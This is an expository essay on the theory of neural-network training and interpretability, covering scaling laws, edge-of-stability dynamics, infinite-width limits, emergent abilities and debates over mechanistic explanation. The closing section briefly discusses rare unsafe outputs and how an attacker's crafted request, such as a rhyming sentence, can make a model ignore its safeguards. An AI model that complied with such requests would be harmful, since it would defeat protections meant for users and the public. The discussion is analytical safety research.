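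The barriers seem to reflect real differences in what the networks compute. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks could look different only because their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would remove the barriers and found none, although their search could have missed one.

This sensitivity is not chaos in the usual sense, where differences grow exponentially and a difference that starts ten times larger than another stays ten times larger until it saturates. In training, neither the distance between the two sets of weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for large and small initial changes were almost the same. A Lyapunov exponent would therefore describe training poorly, and nobody has yet explained the growth that Kwok and colleagues observed.

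Wider networks with fewer layers were more stable, as were networks that began training with smaller steps. Combining both changes reduced the sensitivity at the start but did not remove it. Networks that had already learned one task were usually far more stable when adapted to another. Language models were an exception. On two of five language tasks, the version of BERT with the longest prior training (two million steps) was the most sensitive to small changes. More prior training also sometimes made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable when it learned to solve mathematics problems.

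### Scaling laws for the loss

For networks of one general design, the final loss depends very regularly on three quantities: the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Researchers often write the relationship as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Experimenters find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to networks they have already trained. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. For a language model it cannot be zero, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

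Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that E is 1.8, both exponents are ⅓, and a first network's limited size and limited data each add 0.2 to its loss. Multiplying N by 8 halves the size term, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Every weight is used in the calculation for every token, so the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D.

| Change | Cost | Size term | Data term | Loss |
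|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 times the weights | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 64 times the weights | 64 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| 8 times the weights and 8 times the data | 64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

The last two rows cost the same, but dividing the extra computing between weights and data gives a lower loss. To find the best division, imagine raising N by 1 per cent and reducing D by 1 per cent. The size term falls by a per cent of itself, and the data term rises by b per cent of itself. At the best division, these changes cancel:

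a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

If a and b are equal, the amount of data D should grow in proportion to the number of weights N, so someone with 100 times the computing power should use ten times the weights and ten times the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues reached this conclusion in experiments that included the language model Chinchilla. Developers still use scaling laws to plan how to allocate computing power. But the formula covers only the computing power used in training, and a developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained on more data, because it takes less computation to run.

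Extrapolation is risky because the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with the range of the extrapolation. Increasing N a thousandfold divides the size term by 8 if a is 0.30 and by 11 if it is 0.35. The law also describes only the average error, so it does not determine whether a particular ability will improve smoothly or suddenly.

### Why a power law?

Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations, many of which derive the exponents from the structure of the data. In one explanation, a network with N weights divides the space of possible inputs into about N patches and gives one answer for each. If the data vary in d independent ways, the width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the width raised to some power c, it falls as N^(−c/d). Data that vary in more independent ways would therefore give a smaller exponent, so each improvement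 would need a larger increase in network size.

Another idea is that the data already contain a power law. Word frequencies follow one, for example. Suppose that a task consists of many separate facts and skills, that a network learns the most useful ones first, and that failing to learn the kth most useful adds k^(−1−s) to the loss. A network that has learned the first n is left with

(n + 1)^(−1−s) + (n + 2)^(−1−s) + … ≈ n^(−s)/s.

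If n is proportional to the number of weights, the loss follows a power law with exponent s.

Both arguments lead to a power law, so observing a power law can't decide between them. A better test would be to measure the data and predict the exponent before training the networks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet make such predictions reliably in realistic settings, although there has been recent progress. They add that the measured exponents do not look like the simple fractions that an elementary argument about dimensions might give, and may depend on the network's design and training method as well as the data.

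The scaling laws therefore have less theoretical support than Kolmogorov's spectrum, whose exponent at least follows from comparing units. They are also less universal than the behavior of systems near critical points.

### Central flows

Training often oscillates in a way that looks like a failure of gradient descent. Consider a valley whose loss rises as ½hx² across its width, where h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step changes x to

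x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

If the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, x shrinks with each step. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 105, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so after 50 steps x is over 100 times larger.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in networks trained on all the data at once, the steepest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, rises to about this limit, 2/η. It then hovers near that value while the loss continues to fall, although less smoothly. They called this regime the edge of stability.

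The network does not fly out of the valley because the valley's curvature changes along its length. Let y stand for the position along the valley, so that

L = g(y) + ½h(y)x².

1. When h exceeds 2/η, the oscillation in x grows.
2. The slope along the valley is g′(y) + ½h′(y)x². A large oscillation therefore pushes y towards places where h is smaller.
3. Once h falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down.
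4. The ordinary descent of g then carries the network back towards places with sharper curvature, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging over the oscillation replaces x² with its mean value, s:

dy/dt = −g′(y) − ½s h′(y).

The condition that the sharpness stays at 2/η determines s, so, unlike the averages in turbulence, s needs no further equation. In a real network, y stands for all the other directions, so the weights can keep moving downhill in any direction that does not raise the sharpness. The average path is then smooth and follows a closed equation.

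In 2025, Cohen and colleagues used this idea to derive equations, called central flows, for several training methods. According to Simon and colleagues, these equations closely match the whole training path of realistic networks that process all the data at once. The learning rate affects the average path by setting how strongly the equation penalises sharp curvature.

Most large networks train on random batches, for which researchers have similar equations only in more specialised cases. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, although mathematicians have proved that it does in some simplified ones.

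### Infinitely wide networks

Researchers often let a neural network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, grow without limit, as physicists do with the number of molecules in a gas. The limit is usually unambiguous for a gas, but neural networks have at least two infinite-width limits that behave very differently.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from n neurons, divided by √n. At the start of training, each contribution has a size of about 1 and a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √n and the output has a size of about 1. Training then adjusts the neurons in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. If each contribution changes by d, the sum changes by nd and the output changes by nd/√n = √n·d. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only 1/√n, or about 1 per cent of its starting size in a network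 with 10,000 neurons.

In the infinite-width limit, the neurons barely change during training, but the network's output still changes. Researchers call this lazy training. It is easy to analyse because the output depends almost linearly on the weights. But a network in this limit can't learn new features, such as edge detectors for images, so it lacks much of what makes ordinary networks useful.

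Dividing the sum of n neurons' contributions by n instead of √n means that a change of d in each contribution changes the output by nd/n = d. Each neuron's contribution therefore has to change by as much as the output does. Researchers call this rich training, and it lets a network of any width learn features.

The same choice matters in finite networks. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 200 neurons to reproduce the output of one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

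Simon and colleagues use the term "Discretization Hypothesis" for the idea that practical networks approximate infinite ones. Engineers calculate airflow by replacing a continuous fluid with a grid, and a finer grid gives smaller errors. Similarly, if the hypothesis is right, a larger network performs better because it is closer to the infinite limit. The hypothesis has no precise statement or proof yet, but evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide would count against it.

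### Transferring the learning rate

Understanding rich training is useful in practice because the best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, and finding it by training a large model many times would be extremely expensive.

The best learning rate depends on the network's width. Suppose a neuron receives n inputs of ordinary size, and each training step changes every weight by about η, the learning rate. Because the changes all serve to lower the loss, their effects mostly add up instead of cancelling, and the neuron's total input changes by about nη. In a network ten times wider, the same η changes the input ten times as much, which can make training unstable. Setting η = η₀/n keeps the size of this change constant. Researchers could then find the best η₀ on a network 256 neurons wide and use it at a width of 8,192, where the actual learning rate would be 32 times smaller.

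The full method, called the Maximal Update Parameterization, has separate rules for different layers and for the starting weights. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues tested it on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The best learning rate fell as the networks became wider under the usual settings, but stayed almost the same under the new rules.

The theory concerns infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths. For transfer to work at these widths, the best learning rate has to converge quickly as the width grows, and later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network converge quickly.

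A simpler rule is to change the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Suppose two successive batches have gradients g₁ and g₂. Two steps with learning rate η move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step with the batches combined and the rate doubled moves them by −2η × ½(g₁ + g₂), which is the same. The rule works as long as the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Simon and colleagues compare such rules to the Reynolds number, which engineers can use to predict how a flow will change in a wider pipe without predicting individual eddies.

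### Exact coarse-graining

These theories are approximate or apply to infinite networks. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked when a small set of variables can predict the training of a finite network exactly.

The network with output u = aw shows why the output alone is not enough. When its steps are very small, the output changes at the rate

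du/dt = −K(u − 2), where K = a² + w².

If a and w are both 1, K is 2. If a is 2 and w is ½, the output is still 1 but K is 4.25, so the output starts rising more than twice as fast. Like a pendulum's angle, the output is not a closed description by itself. Adding K closes it, because

dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

contains only u. But two variables have replaced two weights, so nothing has been saved.

Wang and colleagues proved that a set of large-scale variables is closed if and only if any two settings of the weights that give the same values of those variables also give the same rates of change for them. This is the closure condition applied to an instant of training. They then worked out a case in which a closed set has fewer variables than the full network. Their network has 240 ReLU neurons, each with an output weight a, an input weight w and a bias b, which makes 720 adjustable numbers. It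 trains on three inputs, −1, 0 and 1.

Each neuron is switched on by some of these inputs and off for others. Within a group of neurons that respond to the same inputs,

da/dt = pw + qb,  dw/dt = pa,  db/dt = qa,

where p and q depend only on the network's current errors and are the same for the whole group. The product aw therefore changes at the rate

d(aw)/dt = p(a² + w²) + q·wb.

The right-hand side contains only products of two quantities, so the chain of equations stops here, unlike the one in turbulence. For each group, five averages are enough: those of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b². The network had three groups, so 15 variables replaced 720. In a simulation, the 15 variables reproduced the outputs to about one part in ten trillion. An approximation based on lazy training became steadily less accurate.

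The result covers a very narrow class of networks, those trained in infinitely small steps on all the data at once, with a fixed list of inputs and no neuron switching on or off for any of them. The saving also depends on having few inputs. For 100 inputs on a line, there can be 199 groups of active neurons, which would need 995 variables, more than the 720 numbers they were meant to replace.

The 15 variables also predict the outputs for only the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an exact description of the network's output for every possible input needs at least two-thirds as many variables as the network has weights and biases. A much smaller description of a large network must therefore leave out some of what the network does or be approximate, as the pressure of a gas is.

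### Chaos that one neuron's past can predict

A network can also be chaotic without any training. In a recurrent network, neurons feed their outputs back to one another, so their activity keeps changing. If the connections are random and strong enough, this activity is chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

In a very large network of this kind, each neuron receives so many inputs that their sum behaves like random noise. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026) showed in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* that in some infinitely large networks, the exact past of one neuron determines its entire future, so predicting it would not require knowing the connections or observing any other neuron. Researchers have usually assumed that the noise makes a single neuron's future unpredictable.

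This is consistent with the positive Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two slightly different states of the whole network diverge. Yadav and colleagues asked how uncertain one neuron's future is when its past is known perfectly. Their result depends on how smooth the neuron's activity is. If its rapid fluctuations are weak enough, a short stretch of its activity determines the rest, much as the Taylor series of a sufficiently smooth function at one point determines its values elsewhere.

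The nonlinear function in each neuron determines whether the activity is smooth enough to be perfectly predictable in principle. The error function works, but the common choices ReLU and tanh do not. Blurring ReLU or tanh by any amount makes the activity perfectly predictable in principle, but the less the blurring, the shorter the time over which a forecast of limited precision is useful.

No real observer has a perfect record, so the team divided the past into independent components and calculated how far ahead someone could forecast by measuring only some of them. The horizon grows with the logarithm of the number measured, so going from 100 components to 1,000 adds only as much time as going from 10 to 100. In practice, this is the same slow improvement as in the horizon formula for chaotic systems. The infinite network is perfectly predictable, but someone with ordinary instruments would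 gain little from that.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are early parts of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would derive average quantities from the rule for training, as mechanics derives motion from forces, and it would specify where its predictions fail. They give five lines of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
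- Limits such as infinite width make training easier to understand.
- Simple laws describe quantities such as the loss and the sharpness.
- Theory can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate.
- Very different networks and kinds of data show similar behaviour.

The best-known exact solutions are for networks without any nonlinear function, which Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed in 2014. From a suitable start, the task separates into independent components. In a two-layer network, each behaves like the tiny network with equal weights. If s is the component's strength, the output for it grows as

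du/dt = 2u(s − u).

A component of strength s that starts at a small value u₀ reaches half of s after a time of ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ at 0.001, a component of strength 2 takes 1.9 units of time and one of strength 1 takes 3.5. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4 per cent of its final value. A network that follows this equation therefore learns in stages, starting with the strongest patterns. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, though the equation does not describe them exactly.

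Zhang and colleagues found that image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Different networks can also form similar internal representations, although how similar they appear depends on the measure used.

These successes show that some parts of training follow simple laws, but not how much of training does. Simon and colleagues concede that most large-scale statistics follow no simple general law, or at least none that anyone has found. A list of known laws leaves out failed searches, so it is weak evidence for the confident claim in their paper's title.

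They also answer several objections, including that capable people have sought a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that many of the phenomena are recent, that experiments are now quick and informative, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. The reply is reasonable, although its points would hold even if no general theory existed.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of such models would take a long time, but say that partial theories are already useful. Learning-rate transfer is good evidence for this, since it helps with large models that nobody can analyse completely. Some people say that the real need is for a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues answer that both are necessary. The unexplained scaling exponents support this answer, because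 they seem to depend on the data and perhaps on the network too.

Some critics think that only a model's overall behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues reply that scientists will have to study networks at several levels. Other critics expect AI systems to understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people working with AI will make the main discoveries, though this is hard to judge now that an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has passed a formal check. They also argue that, whoever makes the discoveries, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read.

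## Explaining what trained neural networks do

Scaling laws let developers forecast a language model's average loss, but people who use the model want to know whether it can add, translate or write a working program. The average is a poor guide to any one of these skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

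### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as skills that small language models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat the well-known example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

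In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability p⁴. The fourth root of the score on whole sums then gives the accuracy for a single digit.

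| Weights in the model | Whole sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy per digit rises without a sudden jump, by about 20 points when the model roughly doubles in size and by about 40 when it grows thirteenfold.

Schaeffer and his colleagues were right about the scoring, but their argument doesn't make skills easy to forecast. Users care about the stricter score, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. When answers are long, a small error in forecasting the accuracy per token also becomes a large error in forecasting how many answers will be fully right. For an answer of 20 tokens, an accuracy of 90 per cent per token gives 12 per cent of answers fully right, while 95 per cent gives 36 per cent.

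Some jumps also remain when the scoring is changed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer's team found that 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still looked emergent under the new scoring.

### The same recipe, different skills

Both sides of this dispute usually relied on one trained model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer backwards, with hints to mark each digit's position.

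At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Depending on the seed, performance could improve steadily from size to size or jump suddenly. But the share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. Suppose this share is 30, 45, 60 and 75 per cent at four successive sizes. The most common outcome changes from failure to success between the second and third sizes, although the share rises by 15 points at every step.

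To check that the scoring had not created the two clusters, the team replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Both clusters remained. The team also found one real threshold, in the number of layers. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Networks had to be much larger before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one network per size would overestimate the size the skill requires.

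Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. So the team took versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

| Weights in the model | Share of exam questions in the training data | Exam scores across 80 runs |
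|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | mostly near 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | two clusters, one near 0 and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | all around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | all around 25% or more |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means that a network didn't answer in the required format. Much of what the networks gain or fail to gain here is therefore the modest skill of using that format. The networks also shared most of their starting weights, so the experiment only approximates independent training. Still, the loss on exam questions also fell into clusters, while the training loss across the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump. No one could have known from the training loss alone that the exam results were split.

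In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fully separately trained networks from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten networks at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger networks learned it sooner on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump wasn't caused by scoring that gives no partial credit.

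The team traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Suppose that a network has read the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 again. Two kinds of head together can supply the next number:

1. One kind takes information from the previous token, so each number carries a record of the number before it.
2. At the final 8, another kind looks for an earlier token whose record is 8. This is the first 9.
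3. It copies that 9 to the output.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the network saved just before it. Doing this for 16 attention heads recovered most of the skill. So the earlier network already had most of what the skill required, except for the right attention patterns.

A neural network can take a long time to learn which inputs matter. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to predict cellular automata drawn from 256 rules. The networks learned smoothly on short rows, but on rows of 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the three neighbouring cells that matter, the networks learned almost at once. Changing the number of rules or colours didn't alter the delay.

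These results suggest why the average loss can be so regular when individual skills are not. Suppose a network could learn 10,000 skills, and each independently has an even chance of appearing by some point in training. A typical run will then learn about 5,000 of them, give or take 50, but we can't predict which ones. The loss is steady for the same reason the insurer's death toll is. Real skills build on one another, so they aren't fully independent, and the total should vary more.

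A developer might therefore forecast the probability that a model will have a skill. But estimating that probability requires many training runs, and a company usually trains its largest model only once. The evidence also comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights and from fairly simple tasks. Nobody has shown that skills such as long-range planning appear in the same way in models hundreds of times larger.

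### Does a surprising score count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that most of this debate isn't about emergence. In their view, a system shows emergence only if a new, compressed description of it can predict what it will do without the underlying details. A sudden jump isn't necessary, since fluids obey large-scale laws without one. It isn't sufficient either, because a computer program missing its last few lines may do nothing until someone adds them, yet nobody would call the finished program emergent.

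They also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In a gas, it comes from interactions between simple parts, which they call "knowledge-out". In a trained network, much of the complexity comes from the training text and ends up in individually adjusted weights, which they call "knowledge-in". A high test score could simply reflect what training put into those weights. To show emergence, researchers have to find a simpler structure inside the network that explains the score.

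One candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity contained a record of the board, even though its training data did not include one. Krakauer and colleagues consider this finding suggestive but incomplete. They thought the evidence that the network used the record to choose moves was weak, and other researchers had described the record as a large collection of rules of thumb.

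Their standard resembles closure and has the advantage that emergence no longer depends on anyone's surprise. But it leaves a case undecided when nobody has yet found a compressed description. It also doesn't help someone who fears that the next model will suddenly be able to do something dangerous, because the danger is the same whether or not the ability counts as emergent.

### Circuits or large-scale patterns

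Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts responsible. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, and circuits, which are connected features that carry out a computation.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues gave one of the clearest examples. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it had learned to do this with waves:

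1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and represents b in the same way. This places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock.
2. It combines them into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the usual formulas for the sum of two angles.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

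The network uses waves with a handful of values of w, so the correct answer stands out from the others. Removing those waves made the answers worse, while removing the rest did no harm. This is good evidence that the network uses this method.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that large models can be explained mechanistically. They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the effects of every neuron. They also argue that a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, is unlikely to reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, someone could presumably have built a much smaller model.

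They cite past results in the field as evidence. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the network's layers with random ones. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in the language model Chinchilla, but those neurons worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to its main technique for extracting features, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

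The size of neural networks is a weaker reason to doubt that they can be explained than the record of attempts so far. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, but three numbers are enough to describe its large-scale state because most of the molecular details don't affect the pressure. Woodward argues that which details matter depends on the effect being explained. A paragraph could therefore be enough to explain how a model continues a repeated sequence, even if explaining everything the model does would take more.

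Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers might record a model's activity while it processes honest and dishonest statements, find the average difference, and add that difference to the model's activity to make it more honest. This lets them control the model without fully explaining it. The distinction between the two camps isn't sharp, because features are usually patterns across many neurons too. And in the transplant of attention heads, researchers explained a sudden change in behaviour by starting from small parts, which should be unpromising if the top-down argument is right.

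The essay also warns that any compressed explanation loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem, but it applies at least as much to the large-scale patterns the essay recommends.

### Could there be nothing simple to find?

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that there will usually be no general explanation of how they work.

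Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, each cell of a cellular automaton could follow either rule 4 or rule 146 at each step. The goal was a pattern that would start from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switched the rule for one cell at one step, chosen at random, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The program regularly succeeded, but with a different arrangement of rules each time, and most of the arrangements had no recognisable plan. Wolfram could design a simple solution by hand, but the random search usually missed it.

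He takes this as a sign of computational irreducibility, and concludes that people must choose between systems they can understand and systems that can use the full power of computation. But a complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Rule 146, one of the two rules used in this experiment, also produces random-looking patterns, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact large-scale law for it. The result also doesn't carry over to every real network, since the mechanism of the one that adds with waves can be described in three steps.

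Wolfram accepts that an irreducible system always contains simpler pockets, and he gives smooth training curves as an example, but he doubts whether these pockets will involve anything people care about. Rule 110 makes this doubt reasonable, because its known coarse-graining tracks only a pattern that vanishes and never returns.

In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) looked for structure in the weights of a neural network they had trained on a problem whose physics they knew. The network predicted how a very thin gas flows past a regular array of cylinders, a flow that Boltzmann's equation describes. It took a position and a measure of the gas's thinness, passed them through nine layers of 100 neurons, and output the velocity, pressure and stresses. A conventional calculation on a grid links each point mainly to its neighbours, so the team wondered whether the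 weights would show a similar pattern. Instead, the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, much like random numbers.

They suggest that the network and the conventional calculation reach the same result by different routes, one of which gives no physical insight. This may be true, but a bell curve is poor evidence for it:

- A histogram records how many weights have each value and leaves out where they are. If someone shuffled all the weights in a layer, the histogram would be identical and the network would stop working.
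- The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so links between neighbours could be present but scattered across the table of weights.
- Training usually starts from random weights. In lazy training these hardly move, so they would still look random after the network had learned the task.

The network that adds with waves also shows why the choice of description matters, because its method becomes obvious only after a change of variables from numbers to waves. Tucny and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single example. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view of scientific networks. He wrote in 2025 that recent papers had shown how interpretability can help people understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. His company does much of this research, so he has a stake in its success.

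### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues try to settle the dispute over levels by assigning each level to a different field. Their learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks and study quantities such as loss and sharpness. Mechanistic interpretability would be the biology and study features and circuits. Psychology would study a model's abilities, personality and goals. They compare this division to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for any computing system: the physical machinery, the method it follows and the problem it solves.

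They think research at each level can help the others. Circuit researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that a circuit uses only some of the network's parts, and that few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. In return, circuit researchers give theorists specific findings to explain, such as a network learning to add numbers using waves.

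This division seems sensible, because each level is useful for different questions. A developer can choose a learning rate without knowing how the model adds, and a user can't tell from the model's loss whether it will lie. But the three levels may not all have useful laws. The gas has temperature and pressure, and it is still unclear what the equivalent variables inside a language model would be.

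### Do different networks represent things alike?

If networks with different designs and training data ended up with the same internal structure, that structure would be a good place to look for large-scale variables. Researchers compare two networks by how each represents the relationships between inputs, since their neurons don't correspond one to one.

For example, researchers can compare a vision network with a language model using 1,000 captioned photographs. The vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the language model does the same for each caption. For each photograph, the researchers find the ten others with the most similar lists, then do the same for its caption. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 40 per cent. Two unrelated networks would have an overlap of about 1 per cent.

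In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that language models resemble vision networks more closely as they get larger and better. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Simon and colleagues think the explanation may be that the data share structure, since photographs and captions describe the same things.

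Some measures of similarity give high scores by chance, especially for large networks. For example, if there are 100 inputs and each network represents each input as 100 numbers, a linear formula can nearly always convert one network's numbers exactly into the other's, even if both sets are random. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected several measures for chance agreement. After the correction, there was little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained.

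*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The measures of nearest neighbours recorded which inputs are related, while the measures of overall arrangement also recorded how far apart they are. Suppose one network places four inputs along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 4 and 20. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, and the same links form the shortest set joining all four, but the distances are very different.

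In networks for images and language, the researchers measured agreement about which inputs are related separately from agreement about the distances between them. Agreement about which inputs are related increased with the networks' capacity, both among near neighbours and across the whole set, while agreement about distances was much weaker. So the networks seem to share something like a map of connections without a common scale. This is a weaker regularity than physicists find at critical points, where different materials share the same numerical exponents.

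Even if two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, they could use that arrangement differently or hardly use it. To show that a shared pattern works as a large-scale variable, researchers would have to change it and predict the effect on the output, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention heads.

### Wentworth's argument from chaos

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that chaos wipes out most information about a system's details, so only a few large-scale quantities remain useful for predicting what happens far away or much later. Any system that learns to make such predictions, whether a person or a neural network, should then come to use the same quantities.

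His argument resembles the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Let X₀ be the original message and Xₙ what the nth person hears. If each person hears only the one before, information about the original can be lost but never regained:

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0,

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A quantity that keeps falling but can't go below zero must level off. Whatever information survives must therefore pass through the later steps almost perfectly.

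For example, suppose the message has two parts, each either yes or no. Each person passes on the first part perfectly but gets the second wrong 10 per cent of the time. The correlation between the second part and the original shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each person, so it is 0.11 after ten people and about 0.00001 after fifty. Anyone far down the line therefore knows the first part exactly but effectively nothing about the second.

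In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon make the position of each molecule unpredictable to an observer who has measured the molecules with ordinary instruments, but the number of molecules and their total energy stay the same. These two numbers and the volume determine the pressure and temperature. Wentworth's argument therefore leads to the variables that physicists already use.

The argument depends on the observer having limited precision. The exact microstate of a deterministic gas never loses information, which is why Loschmidt's reversed gas could return to its corner. The quantities that survive are those that remain useful to an observer who can't measure or calculate perfectly. This reasonably describes any real observer, but it means that the number of surviving quantities depends on how good the instruments are.

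It's also less clear that only a few quantities survive in the world that language models learn about. People copy names, dates and whole books very accurately, so an enormous number of arbitrary details survive too. The argument also concerns which information is available, and networks can store the same information in different forms. One network might represent temperature directly and another its logarithm. Both would put the same temperatures in the same order, but the distances between them would differ. This would fit the finding that networks are more similar in which inputs they represent as related than in how far apart they place them, but so would many other explanations.

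### Averages and rare failures

People who worry about AI safety often care most about behaviour that is too rare to affect an average. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no dangerous answer. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since a model with that rate would pass the test about 5 per cent of the time. At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 dangerous answers.

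More testing would lower this limit, but only for requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker chooses requests on purpose. If one request in a trillion makes the model ignore its rules, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and it will have no measurable effect on the loss. But once somebody finds it, anyone can use it as often as they like. In much the same way, coin tosses stopped following the statistics of fair coins when thirteen doctors tried to toss heads.

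*Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum essay, argues for a physics of language models, with something like a second law of thermodynamics as the distant goal. A reader replied that a single rhyming sentence can sometimes defeat a model's safeguards, and that an explanation that averages millions of weights into one number would miss the very event developers need to prevent. The reader also thought that a large-scale variable is valuable only if someone can use it to steer the model easily and predictably.

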